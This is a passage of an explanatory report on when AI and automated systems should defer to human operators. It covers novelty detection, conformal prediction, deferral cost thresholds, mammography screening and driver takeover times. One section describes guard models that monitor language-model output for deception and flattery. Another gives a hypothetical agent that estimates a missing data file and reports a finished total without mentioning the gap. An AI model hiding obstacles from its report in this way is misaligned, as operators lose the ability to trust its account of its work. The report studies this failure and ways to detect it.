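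Li and colleagues measured how much of this problem a better formula could fix. They gave a simple program the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as such, which no real detector would have. Even this program couldn't completely separate the harder sets, so the features lacked the information needed to do so. Missing information still caused an error of more than 5% in a very large model trained on internet-scale data. Part of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by over ten percentage points on average, but these differed between sets of unfamiliar images, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind the system would encounter.

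Models often assigned low confidence to familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 models and several test sets.

An obvious remedy is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform other detectors, provided the labelled data are complete and relevant. Nobody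 can assemble such data for unknown unknowns.

*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* accepts that the detectors are poor at recognising new kinds of object. It argues that they measure how much support an input has in the training data, and that a network can't be relied on without such support. They are therefore best used, it argues, to catch subtle changes in familiar material, such as a different camera or poorer lighting, that lower the network's accuracy. In a case study of polyp outlining, the paper estimates that this use would cut the expected lifetime cost per patient by 40% or more.

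The EEG results favour the defence on this point, since the altered recordings were such a change. They also give Li and colleagues some support on generative models, which the critique rejects too. The simplest generative score is the probability the model assigns to a recording. For recordings with the high frequencies filtered out, its AUROC was 0.016, meaning the model rated the altered recording as more probable almost every time. Signal in the Noise scored 0.990 on the same recordings, so detection depends a good deal on which quantity the detector takes from the model.

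The dispute matters less for handovers than for novelty detection itself, because the operator needs to receive the cases the system would get wrong, whether or not they come from a new source. But the dog example still counts against the detectors, because a dog labelled as a cat is both unfamiliar and wrong, and neither confidence nor feature distance reveals it.

### The newest benchmark results

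Test sets have sometimes misled researchers about how good their detectors are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) recorded an AUROC of 0.326 for one detector of unfamiliar documents, far worse than guessing. The documents labeled unfamiliar were memos, but the training data had included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained, the score rose to 0.911. Even in 19 corrected tests, though, no detector without access to the labels matched a program that had them, which could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly in most of the tests.

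Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Annotators found 655 images in its 50,000-image validation set that show things belonging to none of those classes. One is a small fish called a Denison barb, labelled as an electric ray. Since people had once accepted these labels, the objects closely resemble the known classes.

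The team set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, a false alarm rate of 5%. Eight conventional classifiers, each with the best of 21 detectors, accepted 64.4% to 80.2% of the unfamiliar images. One of these classifiers had accepted only 1.2% to 48.2% of the unfamiliar images in 14 older test sets, so those sets made the detectors look much better than they are at rejecting close lookalikes.

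Models that match pictures to words did somewhat better. The researchers gave them names of things outside the 1,000 classes and counted a picture as unfamiliar if it matched one of those names better than a known one. With names invented by a language model, the best system still missed about 51% of the unfamiliar pictures. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, it missed only 6%. The model could already tell a Denison barb from an electric ray, but it needed someone to include "Denison barb" in the list of names.

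*MOOD* (2026) reports worse results for detectors tested on the prediction of materials' properties. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar cases, five detectors accepted between 92.8% and 94.7% of unfamiliar ones on average, close to the 95% that a detector would accept if it rejected 5% of all cases at random.

Larger models help to some extent. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better detection of unfamiliar images as the underlying vision model grows. But higher accuracy on familiar images does not reliably mean better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of a single network, each trained differently, and finds that detection first improves with accuracy and then declines. A team that retrains its classifier to make fewer errors should therefore retest its novelty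 detector.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts doubt scores into a rule with a stated error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that use a language model to choose their next action. Better language models now exist, but the arithmetic is the same.

The designer first collects solved examples. Suppose there are 99 tasks like those the robot will meet, and a person has marked the correct action in each. For every task the designer computes a score, 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means that the model gave the right action little weight. With *N* examples and a target error rate ε, the cut-off is the score at position

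⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

in order from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 examples and a 10% target, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

If this score is 0.82, then in each new task the robot keeps every action that the model assigns a confidence of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Suppose someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model assigns 55% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal one and 10% to everything else. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl, the model might have assigned that action 93%, and the robot would have gone ahead.

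The 90th score works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th among them all. In 90% of cases it is among the lowest 90, and the correct action then stays on the robot's list. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but poor confidence scores make the lists longer, so the operator has to answer more questions. Ren and colleagues report that their method needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives they tried. For tasks with several steps, they used the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step as the confidence for the whole sequence.

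The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 examples. The true rate for a single set varies with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so 87% would not be unusual. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by using 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99 out of 100 such sets would meet the target.

The 90% target is also an average over all tasks. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 900 are ordinary and 100 involve medicines. The robot could meet the target by keeping the correct action in 855 of the ordinary tasks and only 45 of the medicine tasks. It would then drop the correct action in more than half of the tasks where a mistake is most dangerous. A designer who wants the target to hold for medicines needs a separate set of examples for them.

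When the robot moves to a place unlike the one in the examples, the argument about ranks no longer applies. If the 99 examples came from kitchens and the robot now works in a garage, the correct action may score above 0.82 in 40% of tasks instead of 10%. The calculation doesn't detect this change, so the designer would need a novelty detector or a rule about location to catch it.

The error rate also doesn't distinguish between failures where the robot asks for help and failures where it acts without asking. When the correct action is missing from the list, several wrong ones may remain, in which case the robot asks and the operator can stop it. But if only one wrong action remains, the robot carries it out without asking. A 10% error target allows this to happen in anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases.

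### A second source, and the Boeing 737 MAX

All of these signals depend on one stream of data, so they may all look normal when that data is wrong. An independent check uses a source that is likely to fail in different circumstances. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts a camera image, and manhole covers, which cause false radar reflections. Neither problem affects the other sensor, so comparing the two can expose either fault.

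The Boeing 737 MAX shows the difference such a comparison makes. An automatic function called MCAS moved the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. A plane stalls if this angle grows too large. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

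On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor read 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Its input indicated that the plane was close to a stall, and it detected no fault. The right sensor gave the correct value throughout, so this was what Madala and Do call an unknown known. The committee also found that Boeing had not correctly enabled a cockpit message that would have shown that the sensors disagreed. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after a false reading from one sensor had again activated MCAS.

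The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the redesign in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The flight-control computers now compare the two sensors. If the readings differ by more than a calculated amount, the computers switch off MCAS for the rest of the flight and notify the pilots. A false reading from one sensor used to be an unknown unknown for MCAS, and the comparison makes it a known unknown. The new software also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too high, which reduces the harm if it still acts wrongly.

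Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it, so the computers can't carry on with the good one. Switching MCAS off is acceptable here because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that can't work without the measurement needs a third source.

Even three sensors may share a weakness. An Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast near Perpignan on a test flight in November 2008. France's accident investigation bureau found in its final report (2010) that water had frozen inside two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors, leaving both stuck at the same reading. Comparing sensors can miss such a fault because it treats agreement as a sign that they are working.

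Software can check software in a similar way. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) predicts when an object detector will miss something important, such as a person on the road. It does this by measuring the angle between the detector's features and those of a large general-purpose vision model. Predicting misses is useful because a detector that has overlooked a person has no low-confidence answer to report. However, the second model is only partly independent, since mud on a shared camera hides the same information from both models.

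### Language models that decline or ask

A language model can express doubt in words by declining to answer or by asking the user for a missing detail, which amounts to a handover request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that had no known answer, rested on a false assumption or left out something essential. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at many problems, but on average it made them 24% less likely to abstain when they should.

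One cause may be the way developers score their models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model gets for abstaining. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors.

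Asking for clarification takes another skill, because the model has to work out what is missing. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang removed one necessary fact from each problem and gave models a choice of questions to ask. Leading models did well with school mathematics, but in logic and planning they chose the right question only 40–50% of the time. They often chose wrongly even on problems they could solve when given all the facts, so a model that can do a task may still not notice that its instructions are incomplete.

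Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, found much the same with agents that repair program code. The agents had trouble distinguishing vague instructions from complete ones, and so had trouble deciding when to ask for clarification. When they did ask, they obtained important information and their results improved considerably.

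Developers can also add a guard model, a separate monitor that classifies another model's output as safe or unsafe, but it may miss kinds of misconduct that were absent from its training. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) adds a novelty detector, which checks whether the output resembles anything in the training data. In a test covering seven kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of the user, a small guard model with a novelty detector outperformed a guard model 20 times its size without one. As in the EEG study, one signal detects known problems and another detects unfamiliar cases.

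### Noticing an obstacle and reporting it

An agent that works alone for hours may fail to detect a problem, or it may detect the problem and leave it out of its report. In both cases, the operator sees a confident message that the work is finished.

Suppose a user asks an agent to combine sales figures from twelve monthly files, and the March file is missing. An agent that never compares the number of files with the number of months fails to recognise that data is missing. A second agent might log the error "file not found", estimate March from February and April, and deliver the total without telling the user, which is a failure of reporting. A better measure of doubt would help the first agent but not the second, which already had a clear signal and needs an instruction to report every obstacle it meets. That instruction might also prompt the first agent to check its files more carefully.

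The operator does not have to rely on the agent's own account of obstacles that leave a trace in the log. A simple program can search the log for failed commands and missing files, compare them with the final message, and send the operator any that the message omits. It would catch the missing file for March, but not a file labelled "March" that contains the figures for May, because opening that file produces no error.

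## Setting the threshold for handing back

The system requests a handover only if its doubt score passes the threshold. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be, how disruptive a request is, and how often the operator is wrong too.

### The cost rule

Let *q* be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, and *h* the chance that the operator would be wrong about it. Let *C* be the cost of an error and *H* the cost of asking, including the operator's time and any delay. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is *qC*. If it asks, the expected cost is *hC* + *H*, because the operator may also make an error and the request costs *H* either way. The system should therefore hand the case back when

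q > h + H/C

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100, a request carries a loss of 2, and the operator gets 5% of cases wrong. The threshold is 0.05 + 2/100 = 0.07. For a case where the system has a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is 10 if it decides alone and 7 if it asks, so it should ask. If overload raises the operator's error rate to 10%, the threshold rises to 0.12. The expected loss from asking about the same case is now 12, so the system should decide alone.

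More serious errors lower the threshold, but not below *h*, because handing a case to someone more likely to get it wrong doesn't help. With *C* at 1,000 and *h* at 5%, the threshold is 5.2%.

The rule grew out of the engineer C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on machines that recognise printed characters. His "reject option" let a machine withhold its answer for a fixed penalty, *c*. This is the rule above with an operator who is always right, so *h* is zero and *c* equals *H*/*C*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with *c* at 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and withholds its answer in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the estimates have to be accurate only near the thresholds.

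Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, because in a calibrated system a case exactly at the threshold has a chance of error equal to the threshold. Suppose a firm is considering lowering its threshold from 12% to 7%, and finds from its log that this would add 400 requests. If these cases have a 9.5% chance of error on average, the system would get about 38 of them wrong, and an operator with a 5% error rate would get about 20 wrong. At the costs above, the change would save 1,800 in errors and cost 800 in requests. The firm can estimate this without looking up the right answers, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the system is calibrated.

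Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a missed tumour carries a penalty of 1,000, a needless recall 20, and a referral to the radiologist 2, and that the radiologist is always right. When the system's answer is "no tumour", it should refer the scan if the chance of error is above 0.2%. When its answer is "tumour", it should refer the scan only if that chance is above 10%. A single threshold of 10% would lead to far too many missed tumours, while one of 0.2% would send the radiologist almost every scan the system had marked as suspicious.

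The rule also requires a probability, which not every measure of doubt provides. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. A novelty detector measures how far a case is from the training data. To convert this distance into *q*, a designer can look up past cases at a similar distance and count the wrong answers. If 12% were wrong, *q* is about 0.12. There are no past cases for a kind of novelty that has not yet occurred, so the designer has to choose the threshold for it by judgement.

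### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Some systems can also leave a task alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out the thresholds for this case using LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment after opening a message. It could then fill in the appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing.

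Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, called its utility. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of filling it in is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The sums for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and LookOut should choose the option with the highest total. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and asking 0.8 whatever the answer. Acting is then worth *p* and doing nothing 1 − *p*, so LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. These are the same thresholds as in the example of Chow's rule, because asking is again a fifth as bad as an error.

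The thresholds move when circumstances change the utilities. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work. If this raises its utility from 0 to 0.5, acting is worth 0.5 + 0.5*p*, and the threshold for acting falls from 80% to 60%. A user concentrating on something else loses more from an unwanted window, so the threshold for acting should rise. If questions become so disruptive that their utility falls below 0.5, the original LookOut should never ask, since either acting or doing nothing is always worth at least 0.5. Horvitz let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

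LookOut's uncertainty was about what its user wanted, and the user could nearly always resolve it, so *h* was close to zero. The same is roughly true for a software agent with a vague instruction. But a radiologist who receives an ambiguous scan may well misread it, so *h* matters a great deal in that case.

### Rare failures and needless requests

When the cases a detector should catch are rare, as with hate speech, most of its alarms are false even if it is accurate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this point about devices that warn drivers of an imminent crash.

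If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of difficult cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other cases that it flags by mistake, then the share of requests that are genuine is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 cases are beyond what a system can handle, and that its detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The operator receives 19 genuine requests and 499 false ones, so 3.7% of the requests are genuine. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% leaves about 50 false requests and raises the genuine share to about 28%.

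A designer can cut false alarms by building a better detector, or by raising the threshold of the existing one and accepting more misses. If the doubt scores of both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.5% would lower the detection rate from 95% to about 76%.

The table compares the options at the earlier costs of 100 for an error and 2 for a request. It assumes that the system gets all 20 difficult cases wrong and the others right, and that the operator gets 5% of all requests wrong.

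| Arrangement | Requests | Share genuine | Difficult cases missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system never asks | 0 | – | 20 | 2,000 |
| Original detector | 518 | 3.7% | 1 | 3,730 |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 65 | 23% | 5 | 930 |
| Better detector | 69 | 28% | 1 | 580 |

The original detector is worse than no detector. It catches 19 of the 20 difficult cases, but the operator makes about 26 errors in the 518 requests, nearly all in cases the system would have got right. The cost rule gives the same answer without the table. The system would get 3.7% of flagged cases wrong, which is below the threshold of 7%. It is also below *h*, so the original detector would do more harm than good even if errors were a thousand times as costly.

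This result depends on the operator being wrong equally often in easy and difficult cases, which is unlikely. If the operator gets only 0.5% of the easy cases wrong but 20% of the difficult ones, the total for the original detector falls to about 1,770, slightly better than never asking. So the designer needs to measure the operator's error rate on the mix of cases the system will send. Testing on difficult cases alone would be misleading. Even the lower total leaves out how hundreds of needless requests would affect the operator's response to the next one.

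### Training on the operator's errors

One figure for *h* is rarely enough, since an operator may be excellent with some cases and poor with others. Learning to defer is a method that uses records of the operator's past answers to train the system to predict which cases they will handle well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the method to Madras and colleagues, who found in 2018 that allowing for a person's strengths and biases could improve accuracy and fairness over a fixed rejection rule.

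The aim is to minimise the errors made by the system and operator together. A computer can't easily train a model on a bare count of errors, because the count changes in jumps. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute that leads to the same best rule. They gave the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary labels. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is

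−log s(correct label) − [1 if the operator was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer)

where *s* is the share of 100% that the model assigns to an output. The first term rewards the model for giving weight to the correct label, and the second rewards it for giving weight to "defer" whenever the operator was right.

Suppose 70% of scans of a certain kind show a tumour, and the radiologist is right about 90% of them. Training pushes the shares for "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer" towards the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which come to 37%, 16% and 47% of the total. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system hands the scan to the radiologist. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the system would answer "tumour" itself. The system defers exactly when the operator is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer, which is the cost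 rule with the cost of a request set to zero.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, put the price back in. Their system chooses between several people, each with a fee, and can also buy extra information for the person it chooses. It picks the combination with the lowest expected total of errors and fees. Take a case where an error costs 100:

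| Who decides | Chance of error | Fees | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 15% | 0 | 15 |
| A specialist | 4% | 10 | 14 |
| A junior doctor | 10% | 2 | 12 |
| A junior doctor with an extra scan | 5% | 2 + 3 | 10 |

The best choice is the junior doctor with the extra scan, even though the specialist makes fewer errors. Montreuil and colleagues also prove that an obvious way of training such a system can fail. If designers multiply the training scores for the choice of person and the choice of information, an expensive source that nobody would use can make a good expert score badly. In one example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The method picks the second expert, although using the first without advice would halve the loss.

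CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and its partners, determines when existing medical software should hand a case to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC needs no access to the medical images. It uses the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis in past cases to find the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the software. It sends new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

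On past scans from British breast screening, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with an arbiter, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it lowered false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial products. These figures were calculated from old records, so they can't show how clinicians would have behaved if they had known the software was passing them only selected cases.

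Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLACO* that learning to defer also requires many recorded decisions from the people the system defers to, and can perform worse when the mix of cases changes. A hospital that replaced half its radiologists would have to collect much of its decision data again.

### Operators whose accuracy drifts

The same person may also become less reliable over the course of a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Under the cost rule, the threshold should change with the person's reliability.

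Mou and colleagues built two systems that do this. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session, such as the tenth image or the fortieth. The other has a memory of earlier cases and also uses the operator's most recent result. That result is available only for cases the system handed over, and only after someone has checked the operator's answer. The researchers compared both with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time.

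| Task and operator | Measure | Ignores time | Rule for each position | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, annotator 454 | Accuracy | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Small photographs, annotator 1004 | Accuracy | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Small photographs, annotator 54 | Accuracy | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | AUROC | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | AUROC | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
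| Abusive tweets, steadily tiring operator | Accuracy | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

For the photographs, from a standard collection called CIFAR-10, the researchers simulated operators whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. When they also replayed the annotators' actual answers, the system with a memory gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over the ordinary one, although with 200 answers from each person the smallest gain could be chance. For the X-rays, from a collection of 224,316 images called CheXpert, the simulated operator followed a pattern found in a study of tired radiologists. The researchers exaggerated this pattern to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gains in that test are probably larger than a hospital would see.

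Most of the benefit came from accounting for the typical pattern of fatigue. The system with a memory still gained 0.9 to 3.0 points on the photographs when the researchers gave it no information about the operator's results. Recent results mattered more when an operator had an unexpected bad spell, but they added at most about 0.6 points for annotator 454 in the drop that Mou and colleagues highlight. A firm with a predictable working day might therefore get much of the improvement by setting thresholds on a simple timetable.

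A system that adjusts to its operator keeps more cases as the operator tires, so its errors receive less human scrutiny. If it stops deferring altogether, it can no longer detect whether the operator has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check, and warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers. They did not test the systems with clinicians or moderators at work. For a tired radiologist, a break or a second reader may be better than a higher threshold.

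### The Swedish mammography trial

A threshold can also determine how many people look at a case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A large randomised trial gave half the women this standard reading. For the other half, it used an AI risk score to decide whose mammograms needed a second reader.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the arrangement in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after reading the images without them.

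This score is an estimate of the risk of cancer, which is different from the chance that the software is wrong. It is still a sensible basis for the threshold, because a second reader can find a missed cancer only where there is one. These are the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, apart from 306 for whom the software produced no score:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
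|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If a second reader finds one extra cancer for every ten that screening finds, it would take about 140 second readings to find one extra cancer among examinations scored 10, and about 10,000 among those scored below 10. The software's makers calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7% of the women received a 10. A hospital that plans its staffing around such a threshold should check how many of its own cases reach it.

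The full trial assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

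| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. The main question was whether more cancers would be missed as a result, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group's interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target but did not establish that the new arrangement reduces interval cancers.

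Removing second readings can't by itself increase the number of cancers found, so radiologists probably found the 76 additional ones at screening because they had the marks and knew the score. Lång and colleagues designed the trial partly around the expectation that radiologists would look harder at examinations with a high score and recall fewer women with a low one. The trial tested the threshold together with the marks and the visible score, so its results don't show how the threshold would perform with radiologists who could not see the score. All the readings also took place at one centre, with one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists.

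The trial handled missing scores cautiously. When the software failed to analyse an examination, which happened for 342 women in the full trial, two radiologists read it as usual.

### Confident errors and the threshold

The cost rule uses the system's own estimate of *q*, so it can't catch a white dog that a classifier labels as a cat with 99.9% confidence. The estimate is then 0.1%, which is below the threshold of *h* (5%) that would apply even if requests were free.

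A designer could ignore the rule and lower the threshold further. In the earlier example, the original detector missed one of 20 difficult cases and made 499 false requests. If the scores follow the same bell curves, a threshold low enough to catch 99.9% of difficult cases would also flag 42% of the other cases, producing about 4,200 false requests. Even then, catching the missed case depends on its having a doubt score typical of difficult cases. A confident error has a score like those of the easiest cases, so the operator would have to check nearly everything to find it.

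*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better than a single threshold on remote-sensing images. For the classifier of cats and dogs, a designer might require much higher confidence for "cat" than for "dog", but would first need labelled examples showing that "cat" is the less reliable answer.

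The mammography trial had some protection against such errors, because a radiologist read every examination whatever its score. The six cancers among women with scores of 1 to 7 would have been silent failures if the software had cleared those women without a radiologist. Radiologists also had information that the software lacked. In the first part of the trial, they recalled 440 women with scores below 10, of whom 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump.

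A single reader missed some cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so a second reading triggered by that score would have missed more than half. Many of these cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time, since only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

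## Timing and wording the request

The threshold determines which cases the operator receives, but an operator may still handle a justified request badly if the alert is easy to miss, comes too late or doesn't make clear what to do. Most of the evidence on timing comes from studies of how quickly drivers resume control. The evidence on wording comes mainly from experiments in which a classifier passes difficult cases to a person.

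### From noticing to stable control

A driver who is reading when the car requests a handover has to notice the alert, look up, take hold of the wheel, work out what is happening, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. The car may take several more seconds to settle into steady motion. Researchers usually report *takeover time*, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. Many record this action once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%.

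A short takeover time doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) explain in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that a driver can look straight at a hazard without registering it. At junctions, for example, some drivers look towards an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it.

Takeover time doesn't measure how well the driver drives. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that fast responses can come with abrupt braking, large sideways movements and smaller safety margins. A driver who swerves after 1.5 seconds has a better takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after 3 seconds.

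Drivers first act long before their attention returns to normal. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an experiment on public roads in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a long takeover time doesn't always indicate difficulty.

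The table shows how the average changed when an experiment varied one condition.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
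| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of handheld devices is better supported, appearing in all three analyses by Zhang and colleagues. Moving the arms from a device to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a request could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

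Practice complicates the other results. Most of the studies tested each participant in several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not the driver's first. A car owner who gets a first request after months of uneventful driving may respond more slowly than the participants did.

Designers also need to know how long the slowest drivers take. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the average (a correlation of 0.82). In one experiment tabulated by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal curve can approximate. The curve's two parameters are

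σ² = ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) = 0.166

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 = 1.383

This gives a median of e^1.383, or about 4 seconds. One driver in twenty would take more than 7.8 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 10.3. A car that allowed 7 seconds would not give about 8% of these drivers enough time, though some of them might have acted faster in an emergency, since the experiment involved little urgency.

The curve can't be trusted for the rarest cases. Some participants in takeover experiments never respond, and the published averages leave them out. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much time is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

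### From simulators to roads

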